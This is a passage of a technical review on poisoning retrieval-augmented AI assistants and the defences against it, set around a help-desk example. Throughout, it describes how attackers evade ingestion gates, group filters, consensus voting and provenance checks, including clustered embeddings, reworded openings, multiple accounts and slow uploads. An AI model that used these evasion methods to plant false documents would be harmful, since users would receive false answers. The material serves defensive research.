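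Other scans look for unnatural text, often by measuring its perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each next token easy to predict. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose between 40 equally likely tokens. Attackers who use HotFlip, which swaps tokens one by one to move a text's embedding, usually end up with gibberish. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) measured a median perplexity of about 32,000 for such texts, against 41 for ordinary documents. A filter set to reject 1% of ordinary documents rejected all of the gibberish. But it rejected none of the texts that repeated the target question's wording and then made a false claim, which had a median perplexity of 33.

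A scanner can also look for that repeated question. Bin Munir and colleagues discard a passage if its first 20 tokens overlap too much with the user's question. On Natural Questions, this check alone cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 4%. Rewording the opening defeated the check, which then removed an average of 0.01 passages per question, while 4.97 of the five planted texts still reached the top 50 results.

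This check runs after retrieval because it needs the user's question. An operator could run it during ingestion against a list of common questions, but FAQ pages and legitimate support tickets often begin with a common question too.

### A gate based on reference queries

Another kind of screening is based on where a document's embedding lies rather than on its wording. Researchers call a document a hub if its embedding is close to those of an unusually large number of queries. Zhong and colleagues designed the passages they planted in 2023 to be hubs.

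*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) presents a tool that scans an existing index for hubs. The tool found 90% of planted hubs when it could flag only 0.2% of documents, and all of them when it could flag 0.4%. But a hub can affect answers until the next scan. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) therefore applies a similar test before a document becomes searchable.

Their gate keeps a list of M reference queries, which stand in for the questions people might ask. For each reference query qⱼ, it records τⱼ, the similarity of the document now in kth place. A new document d would enter that query's top-k only if its similarity to qⱼ exceeded τⱼ. The document's score is the share of reference queries for which this happens:

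h(d) = (number of reference queries with sim(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ) ÷ M

The gate admits the document if h(d) is below a threshold θ and otherwise holds it for review. Pathak and Sharma chose θ so that the gate would hold 1% of a separate set of 5,000 harmless documents. With 5,571 reference queries and k set to 10, θ was 0.0007, so the gate holds any document that would enter the top ten for about four or more of the reference queries.

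The gate caught every planted hub at the main test setting when the attacker could place embeddings directly, and an average of 91% when the attacker had to produce real text. It added about 3% to ingestion time per document. It held back only 1.1% of general overviews and definitions, which one might expect to resemble hubs.

The gate also held back 862 of the 1,000 legitimate documents retrieved by the most queries. In the help assistant, it could well stop some of the most useful documents, such as the manual's page on password resets, until a person approved them. The false ticket about password resets might still pass, because it only has to rank highly for one question and its close variants. Pathak and Sharma's scope for the gate excludes attacks on a single question and attacks that use several documents together.

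### Ten documents around one question

In August 2026 they took up both in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, where they attacked their own gate. The corpus again held 100,000 documents from public collections on finance, medicine and science, this time embedded with the model BGE-large. They had 10,200 real queries to choose targets from, and the gate still had a 1% false-positive rate. The attacker knew the embedding model, the reference queries and the threshold.

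The simplest attack places one document exactly where the target query is. The gate admitted such a document for 50.6% of the queries, more often for unusual queries, which have few reference queries nearby, than for queries close to the average. When the gate rejected the document, the attacker could get it admitted by moving it slightly away from the average query. After the typical move needed, the document still had a cosine similarity of 0.986 to its target.

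One document takes one place in the results, so the attacker plants m of them around the target in a tight cluster. If q′ is the target's embedding after any small move, each planted document is

dᵢ = normalise(q′ + δgᵢ)

Here gᵢ is a random sideways direction, δ is the size of the step, and normalising scales the result to length 1. With a small δ, each document had a similarity of about 0.98 to the target, and about 0.68 was enough to enter the top ten. Three documents took three of those places, five took five, and ten took nearly all ten. On a live HNSW index, ten documents took an average of 9.9 places. The gate had almost no effect because each document ranked highly for too few reference queries to fail it.

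These documents were embeddings that the researchers put straight into the index. To test whether the attack could change an answer, they also wrote ten ordinary texts for each target, made of the query's terms and a statement that the correct answer was ZQX-77341. All of these texts passed the gate, and they took all ten places for each target. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, then gave the invented code in 88% of its answers, compared with none when the planted texts were absent.

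An invented code makes scoring easy because the model can't produce it by chance or from its training. It is also an absurd answer to most questions, so a believable lie might work even better. However, the prompt contained no honest passage to contradict the code, and the only defence was the gate that examines documents one at a time.

### Checking documents as a group

Ten nearly identical uploads should be easy to notice when they are checked together. Pathak and Sharma added a filter that measures how similar each new document is to the others admitted in the same batch. They set it to flag 1% of honest bulk uploads on a single topic, and it caught every tight cluster.

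The attacker's reply was to increase δ. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, random sideways directions are almost at right angles to each other, which gives two simple approximations:

similarity to the target ≈ 1 ÷ √(1 + δ²)

similarity to each other ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + δ²)

As an attacker spreads the documents out, their similarity to each other falls faster than their similarity to the target. The attacker can therefore make them different enough that they no longer look like copies, while keeping each one close enough to the target to be retrieved. With δ between about 0.4 and 0.7, the documents passed the similarity filter and still took all ten places in the results.

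Pathak and Sharma then added a second group filter, which counts how often documents in a batch would appear in the results for the same reference queries. The table shows one run against both group filters and the original gate. The two similarity columns come from the approximations above.

| Sideways step δ | Similarity to target | Similarity to each other | Places taken, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
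| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

At a step of 1.00, a third of the documents were too far from the target to reach the top ten. With the best choice of δ, the attacker kept an average of 4.5 places across five runs. Stricter filters didn't reduce that average at any false-positive rate up to 10%. The average reached zero only at a setting that flagged every honest upload on a single topic.

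The figure of 4.5 depends heavily on the set-up. It rose to 7.8 on a collection of general web content. When the researchers rebuilt the filters for five embedding models, it ranged from 7.6 to 9.3, with BGE-large itself at 8.8. But a real attacker has to write text whose embedding lands at the right distances, which is harder than choosing the embedding values directly. We still don't know how often a fluent attack would get past all the defences and change the answer, because the 88% result came from fluent text tested without the group filters, while the contest with those filters used only embeddings.

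An attacker can also keep poisoned documents from being examined together. Someone who files one ticket a day from different accounts never creates a batch to inspect. Large databases split their index across several machines, called shards, and if each shard checks only its own uploads, ten related documents on ten shards appear unrelated.

### Why an honest upload can look the same

Suppose the firm behind the help assistant launches a new product, and an engineer uploads ten pages about its error messages. The pages resemble each other, and their embeddings have few older documents nearby. They also have few reference queries nearby, because hardly anyone has asked about the product yet. Ten false tickets about one of those error messages would form much the same pattern. The two sets differ in who wrote them and whether their contents are true, which can't be determined from the positions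 of the embeddings.

Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and honest batches, using every measurement from their filters and several more. It scored 0.46 at separating attacks from honest uploads in the same sparse places, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. With the threshold set to flag 1% of a mixed stream of honest uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the honest uploads from those sparse places.

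This result depends on which honest uploads the attacks are compared with. The researchers made the matched uploads by taking batches of real documents on one topic and moving their embeddings to places where the gate would admit an attack. When real batches were left in their natural positions, including batches on niche topics with little coverage, the same classifier scored 1.00. If honest documents rarely land where the attacks do, an operator could hold back everything that arrives there and catch few honest documents. A firm that often adds documents on new subjects would probably hold back more of them, but it could only find out how many from its own upload history.

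Proposition 1 in the paper puts the argument in general form. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of honest batches of the same size. For any filter that decides from the new documents' embeddings and the reference queries alone,

share of attacks flagged − share of honest batches flagged ≤ TV(A, B)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If TV were 0.1, a filter that flagged 1% of honest batches could flag at most 11% of attacks.

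The inequality holds for any two distributions, so the argument depends on whether TV is close to zero. A classifier's failure to tell the two distributions apart is evidence that it is, but not proof, since a better classifier might find a difference. TV would be far from zero if B contained only honest batches like those the classifier separated perfectly.

The paper's abstract concludes that every filter at ingestion fails, which is broader than the proposition supports. The proposition's limit doesn't cover a filter that reads the text and compares it with the manual, because such a filter uses more than embeddings. It also doesn't cover checks on who supplied a document.

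### Watching what people ask

Pathak and Sharma get around the limit by waiting until people use the documents. For each query, their detector combines the share of the top ten results that entered the index recently with the number of different queries that retrieve the same group of new documents. A legitimate upload about a new product should start to appear for various questions about it, whereas a poisoned cluster built around one question should rarely appear for others.

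They tested the detector with attacks on 300 target queries and 300 honest uploads on new topics. It caught all 300 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and did not flag any of the 714 harmless queries that retrieved the honest uploads.

The questions came from the same public research collections as the rest of the experiment, and the corpus was a fixed snapshot, so the test had no real users whose interests changed from week to week. If each of the 714 queries retrieved one of the uploads, each upload was retrieved by an average of 2.4 queries, not many more than the single query that marks an attack. A legitimate page that only one employee ever asks about could easily be mistaken for a poisoned one.

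The 100% figure would probably not survive an attacker who knew about the detector. Pathak and Sharma list four ways to evade it and tested none of them:

- Target a popular question and accept fewer places in the results.
- Spread the planted documents over several questions that people really ask.
- Add the documents slowly, so that they no longer count as recent.
- Ask the assistant questions that retrieve the documents, which creates false demand.

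The help assistant is exposed to all four. Users often ask about passwords, so many real queries would retrieve false tickets about them. Staff at a client company can use the assistant, so they could submit queries that retrieve their own tickets. A stranger who can only send email could still file false tickets and wait for them to age.

The detector also works as a monitor when run periodically over recent searches. An employee may already have received the wrong address by the time it raises an alarm, but an early alarm would protect people who ask later.

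### Answering from each passage separately

Other defences are meant to limit how much poisoned passages influence the answer once they have been retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately for each retrieved passage, so a malicious passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. If a passage contains nothing relevant, the model replies that it doesn't know.

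For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose one of ten passages is malicious, and the other nine produce six votes for the right answer, two for the runner-up and one abstention. The malicious passage can raise the runner-up to three votes at most, so the right answer wins whatever that passage contains. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the benign passages is greater than the number of malicious ones.

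Free-form answers need another step, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords that reach a minimum count and prompts the model to answer again from those alone. The default minimum is 0.2n or 3, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer.

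With one malicious passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. With five malicious passages among ten, they could guarantee none. They used models from 2023, but the counting rule doesn't depend on the model.

The vote can fail much earlier than that, because legitimate passages that don't answer the question aren't counted. Suppose the search returns one page from the manual with the right reset address, one false ticket, and eight unrelated passages. Only two passages produce an answer, so the minimum count is 0.4, and both addresses pass it with a count of one. The model then has to choose between them without seeing the passages they came from. The benchmark of poisoning attacks showed that this situation is common for Natural Questions.

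### Newer consensus methods

Several later defences look for agreement among the retrieved passages before the model writes anything. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes every possible group of three passages and combines the embeddings in each group. It chooses the group that lies closest to more than half of the others, and gives the model a weighted average of that group's three embeddings. Attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time in the paper's main tests, which included GPT-5-mini.

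The guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain no poison. Eight passages form 56 groups of three. One poisoned passage leaves 35 groups clean, which is enough, but two leave only 20, which is too few. With many passages, a poisoned share p leaves about (1 − p)³ of the groups clean, so p must stay below about 21%.

Repeating the count for ten retrieved passages shows how quickly the margin disappears. The middle column gives the best case for a vote, in which every unpoisoned passage contains the right answer.

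| Poisoned passages among 10 | Votes for the right answer | Clean groups of three, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 84 |
| 2 | 8 | 56 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A group of three loses its honest majority with two poisoned passages, and a simple vote loses its majority with five. The coordinated attack took 9.9 places on the live index, leaving no honest majority. It still held 4.5 places after the group filters, which would bring a vote close to a tie at best.

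*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model, then removes the passages whose effect differs most from the majority's. With one poisoned passage among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time. The method assumes that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, but with about four of ten poisoned, the answering model already gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. Once most passages are poisoned, the honest ones become the outliers, and a filter of this kind will tend to remove them.

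Giving more weight to passages from reliable sources can help when the poison comes from less reliable ones. *ReliabilityRAG*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, does this. However, its guarantee covers only a limited amount of corruption, and somebody has to decide which sources are reliable. Retrieving more passages can also restore an honest majority, but only if the extra passages answer the question, and the attacker can respond by filing more tickets.

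### Defences that don't need a majority

TRACE, a detection method described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), flags possible poisoning when the same influential words recur in several retrieved passages. It can work even when every retrieved passage is poisoned. In a balanced setting, it caught more than 80% of PoisonedRAG attacks overall and raised false alarms on about 13% of ordinary questions.

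Genuine passages also repeat each other. Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and the false-alarm rate on these questions rose to 39%. A firm that wrote several accurate pages about password resets to crowd out false ones would therefore set off more false alarms on that subject.

Bin Munir and colleagues instead have a model compare each passage with what it learned in training and drop passages that clearly contradict it. Against reworded poison on Natural Questions, adding this check to their other two lowered the attack's success rate from 32% to 15%, but took 16 to 19 seconds per question. The check abstained on all ten questions they tried about events after the model's training. The model has never learned a company's password-reset address either, so the check would keep both the manual's address and the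 false one.

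## What do source checks, quarantine and revocation add?

It is often impossible to tell from a ticket's text that it is false, but the ticket system records which account filed it and when. The firm that runs the help assistant can use this to limit what some writers can do, hold back new text until somebody has checked it, and remove what a dishonest account supplied.

### Giving some writers less room

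The firm could keep the manuals in one collection and put wiki pages and tickets in another. The assistant would search the manuals first and search the other collection only if no manual chunk was similar enough to the question. A false ticket about password resets would stay out of the answer as long as the manuals covered the subject. However, answers could be worse for questions that the manuals cover badly. Someone with a new error message might get the manual's general advice about errors because the assistant never searched the tickets, even though one contained the solution.

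Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, describes a softer version for government agencies, which keeps everything in one search but adjusts the ranking:

score = similarity × τ^α

Here τ is the trust level of the source, from 0.1 for unsigned documents to 1 for official legal texts, and α sets how strongly trust counts. Suppose the firm gives its manuals a τ of 1, wiki pages 0.6 and tickets 0.3. The table applies the formula to the question "How do I reset my password?"

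| Chunk | Similarity | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket with the wrong address | 1 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Manual: resetting a password | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Wiki page: logging in from home | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

If the model receives two chunks, an α of 1 excludes the ticket, but an α of 0.1 doesn't. With α at 1, though, any manual page with a similarity above 0.3 would outrank a ticket that answered the question perfectly. In Patil's tests, attacks failed at every α from 0 to 3. Trust doesn't affect the ranking when α is 0, so other parts of RAGShield must have stopped the attacks. The results therefore give no evidence that the weighting helps.

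The firm could instead have a person approve each wiki edit and ticket before the connector copies it. Reviewing 60 new items a day at two minutes each would take two hours. The reviewer would also have to look up the correct reset address in a source other than the ticket. It would take less work to index only the solution that a support agent writes when closing a ticket. The assistant would then have no information about a problem until somebody had solved it, and a busy agent might still paste in the customer's words.

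A limit on how many of the top-k places one source may fill needs no reviewer. If each account may fill c places, an attacker who wants m places needs

accounts = m ÷ c, rounded up

With five places and a limit of one per account, the attacker needs three accounts to take a majority and five to take every place. With a limit of two, the attacker needs two accounts for a majority and three for every place. Even under the limit of one, a single account can take one place, which is sometimes enough to change the answer.

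The limit is more useful alongside defences that depend on an honest majority. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines checks at ingestion, retrieval and generation, and reduced an attack's success rate from 79% to 1% when the attacker didn't adapt to them. Two of its three checks recover the correct answer only while poisoned texts are a minority of the top-k. A limit of one place per account would keep an attacker with one account in the minority, but the attacker could get around it by opening three accounts with free email addresses.

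Counting organisations instead of accounts would make the limit harder to defeat. The firm could treat all of a client's staff as one source, and everyone who writes in from an unknown address as another. But all honest strangers would then share one place in the results, and an attacker who repeated the user's question would often take it. The firm would also have to exempt the manuals, because one administrator may have written all five pages that a user needs.

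### Signed records of origin

These rules work only if the operator can trust the record of who supplied each document. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz store a provenance record for every chunk. It holds the chunk's address, the identity of its source, the ingestion time, any scan results, and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. The software signs the record with a private key that only the operator holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the record.

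Signing took about 56 microseconds per chunk, and each record takes up 575 bytes, so 10,000 chunks would take about half a second to sign and their records would fill less than six megabytes. Managing keys and deciding what to do with old, unsigned documents would be much more work for a firm.

A chunk with a valid signature can still be false, and the identity in the record may be easy to acquire. RAGtrap can identify a website by its domain, so whoever buys an expired domain gets that site's identity. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a study of two public image datasets in which $60 worth of expired domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of each dataset.

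Patil tested a system that refuses every document without a valid signature. The test used a corpus of 500 passages from Natural Questions, along with 63 attack documents and 200 questions.

| Attacker | Success without a defence | Success against the signature check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% |
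| Insider who adapts to the defence and adds supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% |

An insider with valid credentials succeeds exactly as often as if there were no check. The saleswoman who planted a fake report in Copilot would also have had a genuine signature. The attack success rates without defenses are low partly because there were few attack documents for 200 questions (only ten in the basic insider attack), so they aren't comparable with PoisonedRAG's.

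Few firms could sign all their old documents at once. For a corpus in which a share p of the documents has valid signatures, Patil gives this limit for outsiders:

attack success ≤ (1 − p) × attack success without the defence

If 99% of the documents had signatures and the undefended rate were 97%, the formula would give a rate below 1%. The proof depends on the attacker's chances being proportional to the unsigned share of the corpus, but five texts can fill the top-k in a corpus of any size. If the unsigned 1% included five poisoned texts about password resets, the assistant could give the wrong address nearly as often as it would with no defense. The formula is reliable only when p is 1.

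To catch insiders, the full RAGShield system compares each new document with the existing ones. It flags a document if it covers the same subject as an official text without being a near copy, if few other documents support it, or if it lies far from the average for its topic. With these checks, none of the attacks in the table succeeded.

Patil also reports no false alarms, but this result is a less reliable guide to everyday use. The checks skip documents already in the corpus, and the only new documents Patil describes adding were attacks. The subject check flags any new document whose similarity to an official one is between 0.55 and 0.92, and a legitimate page that extends the manual could easily fall in that range.

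Insiders could also get around the checks by editing existing documents. When Patil changed a single number in each of 20 passages, such as 1788 to 1789, the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, and the checks ignored them as part of the established corpus. Patil proposes storing a hash of every approved document and requiring new approval for any change, but did not test this. The help assistant's firm could require a second administrator to approve each edit to the manuals, so that one dishonest administrator could not change them alone, although even correcting a typo would then take two people.

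A later version of the paper describes a check that compares facts instead of embeddings. The check extracts the numbers from each document and compares them with a register built from several sources. On 2,742 passages from the US tax authority, none of 430 attacks got through, while a check based on embeddings missed 82% of them. Attackers who knew how the register worked got 43 of 139 altered claims past the check by writing numbers in forms the software didn't recognise, such as "fifteen thousand" or "$15.5K".

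An email address is also easy to extract, so the firm could keep a register of its official addresses and hold back any document that gives a different one for password resets. The firm would have to update the register before changing an address, or the check would block the correct new page.

### Showing new documents for a limited time

Checks take time, and the operator has to decide whether people can search a document in the meantime. In October 2026, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* proposed a compromise that lets a new document appear at once but hides it if nobody has approved it by a deadline. A document can be in one of these states:

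- Provisional: searches can return the document while checks are under way.
- Trusted: the document has passed its checks and stays searchable.
- Hidden: the deadline passed without an approval, so searches skip the document.
- Revoked: an operator or a later alert has withdrawn the document.

A document must pass both a source check and a content check to be approved. The paper cites Patil's insider result as the reason not to rely on provenance alone. A document approved late moves directly from hidden to trusted, so each document has at most one provisional period.

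For a document x, the protocol guarantees that

E_u(x) ≤ T_p(x) + δ_hide(x)

E_u, the unvetted exposure, is the time during which searches can return the document without an approval. T_p is the approval deadline, counted from when the document first becomes searchable. δ_hide is the delay between that deadline and when searches stop returning the document. In one test with the vector database Milvus, δ_hide was about 0.43 seconds at the 95th percentile, so with a one-second deadline, an unapproved document could stay searchable for about 1.43 seconds.

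The guarantee that unapproved documents leave search by the deadline depends on a timer that runs separately from the checks. In a simulation with a heavy backlog, these documents stayed searchable for about 50 times as long as the deadline allowed when the timer had to wait in the same queue as the checks. With a separate timer, they left search at about the deadline.

The main experiment compared four ways of admitting documents to a corpus of 600 newsgroup posts. The attacker added six texts that repeated target questions. The researchers ran five versions of the test with a one-second deadline and a checker that made no mistakes but had a backlog.

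| Rule for new documents | Median number of searches that returned poison |
|---|---|
| Admit at once, never check | 49 |
| Check first, then admit | 0 |
| Admit at once, check with no deadline | 34 |
| Admit at once, hide after the deadline | 7 |

The deadline caused the drop from 34 to 7. When the checker kept up with new documents, both rules gave a median of 3, because the checks finished before the deadline. Under backlog, deadlines of 0.15, 0.3, 1 and 2 seconds led to 1, 3, 7 and 14 poisoned searches, so a longer deadline gives the attacker more time.

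Checking first let no poison through, but under backlog clean documents took 6.3 seconds to become searchable, compared with at most 3 milliseconds under the deadline rule. The deadline rule gained honest writers only roughly one second of visibility, however, because all six clean documents reached the deadline before the checker got to them and disappeared from the results. They were missing for a median of 5.3 seconds, so they typically returned at about the time the check-first rule would have shown them.

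The help assistant would gain even less, because its connector collects new tickets every 15 minutes and an automatic check would add only six seconds. Checking first is the better choice there. A deadline is more useful when checks take hours, as they might if a person does them. But if the deadline is ten minutes and review takes a day, an attacker could keep a false ticket visible all day by filing a new copy every ten minutes, or 144 in total. The protocol limits how long each document is exposed, so the firm would also need to limit how many documents each sender can submit. It could also set different deadlines for different sources, letting employees' pages appear for a limited time before review while holding strangers' tickets until they are approved.

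Searches also returned the poison for some questions it wasn't written for. It came up for 75% to 88% of the questions the attacker had targeted, 12% to 38% of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated ones. A false ticket that repeats "How do I reset my password?" might therefore turn up when somebody asks about a locked account. The experiment measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed.

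### When the checker approves a false document

The bound limits how long a document stays unchecked. If a checker wrongly approves a poisoned document, that document becomes trusted and can stay searchable until somebody revokes it. When the researchers made the checker approve one, two or three of the six poisoned texts, the median number of poisoned searches rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15 respectively.

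They then replaced the perfect checker with a real detector, tuned for texts that repeat themselves. It caught 125 of 128 such texts but only 4 of 64 written in another way, and it rejected 65 of 320 clean documents. In a replay with 300 new documents, the detector wrongly approved 38, all of which were still searchable when the test ended. It also wrongly rejected 29 clean documents, which searches then left out. An operator using a detector this unreliable needs a good way to remove documents after approval.

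### Revoking an item, a batch or a source

Suppose an attacker steals a support agent's password on Monday and uses the agent's account to save three false wiki pages. The account has 60 pages in the index, eight of them added since the theft. A colleague notices one of the false pages.

| What the operator revokes | False pages removed | Good pages lost |
|---|---|---|
| The page that the colleague found | 1 of 3 | 0 |
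| Everything from the account since Monday | 3 of 3 | 5 |
| Everything from the account | 3 of 3 | 57 |

How much to revoke depends on what the operator knows. If a bad page was an honest mistake, revoking that page is enough. If somebody stole the password, the other recent pages are suspect too, and if nobody knows when the theft happened, the operator may have to revoke everything and restore the good pages after review. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* recommends the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. This requires each embedding to have a lineage record of its document, version, source and the batch it arrived in.

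In the paper's test, revoking by item, by batch and by source each removed every poisoned document. Collateral removal, the loss of clean documents, was about 83% when revoking by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. The item figure assumes that the operator already knows which items are poisoned.

Kapelinski and Kreutz built 206 documents, each mixing genuine chunks with three planted ones. Revoking the attacker's source removed all 618 planted chunks and no clean ones, while deleting the whole documents also removed 672 clean chunks. The revocation result looks better than the 83% because they assigned every planted chunk to one identity that had supplied no honest content. That setup fits a stranger who opens an account to attack the firm, but a stolen employee account will usually have supplied many genuine pages.

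Revocation can start only after someone has traced a false chunk to its source. With RAGtrap, the investigator hashes the suspect text and looks up the matching record, which took 79 microseconds in the tests. An existing method that uses a language model to judge each passage took 1.7 seconds, caught 96% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. This method needs no provenance records, so it remains useful for documents indexed before the firm began keeping such records.

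The hash lookup needs an exact copy of the stored text. It traced 99% of poisoned chunks when the text was unchanged, but only 50% when the researchers rewrote half of the suspect texts. An assistant's answer usually rewords its sources, so an investigator who has only the answer can't rely on the lookup. Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend logging the identifiers of the chunks used for each answer and reading the suspect chunk back from storage.

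RAGtrap also gives no source when two sources supplied identical text. An attacker could exploit this by filing the same false ticket from two accounts, and the investigator would have to examine both records by hand. Revocation can also miss copies, such as a wrong answer that a support agent saved to the wiki under their own name.

### Revocations have to outlast backups

A backup made before a revocation still lists the revoked pages as trusted, so restoring it would make them searchable again. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* therefore advises operators to keep tombstones, permanent marks for revoked items, and to apply them whenever they restore or rebuild an index. Operators need to store the tombstones apart from the backup, or restoring it would erase them.

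If the firm keeps backups for 30 days, it must keep each tombstone until the last backup containing the item has expired. A list of old chunk identifiers may not be enough, because rebuilding an index from its sources can give the same text new identifiers. Recording the text's hash as well would let the software recognise an exact copy. RAGtrap also marks the source as revoked and refuses further content from it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* did not test restoring a backup or rebuilding an index, so the advice rests on reasoning about how backups work.

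### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives four recommendations for RAG systems. They have unequal support from experiments.

| Recommendation in the 2025 edition | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Divide the data by who may read it, and enforce those permissions | Good for preventing leaks. Arceo and Narsing's access gate reduced them to zero, but they planted no false documents. |
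| Validate data, and accept it only from trusted and verified sources | Good against outsiders in Patil's test. A signature check alone did nothing against insiders. |
| Review combined data, and tag and classify it | Source tags made revocation precise in Kapelinski and Kreutz's test. None of these experiments measured how well human reviewers catch false documents. |
| Keep detailed, unalterable logs of retrieval | Indirect. Kapelinski and Kreutz traced nearly all poisoned chunks when they had the stored text, but did not test a log in a working product. |

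The entry does not mention deadlines for unchecked documents or the revocation of everything from one source. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list on 3 August, with vector and embedding weaknesses ninth of the ten risks, according to SC Media. Cyber Security News summarises part of the new advice as "Authorize Before Retrieval", which means strict access checks on vector databases and RAG pipelines. Like other read permissions, these checks don't prevent poisoning.

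The closest government guidance is SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. Patil matches parts of RAGShield to 15 of its controls, including integrity checks, change control and audit records. The mapping is Patil's own, and it shows where such a system would fit into a federal agency's existing duties, but not that the controls stop poisoning. In testing, insiders who edited existing documents got past RAGShield. Change control is the control most relevant to that attack, but Patil proposed it only after the test.

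There is much less research on these controls than on attacks. Of the 135 works that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 mainly describe ways to poison stored knowledge before retrieval, and only four mainly describe defences that protect its integrity, track its provenance or repair it. The review covers work published through April 2026, so it does not include the October protocol.
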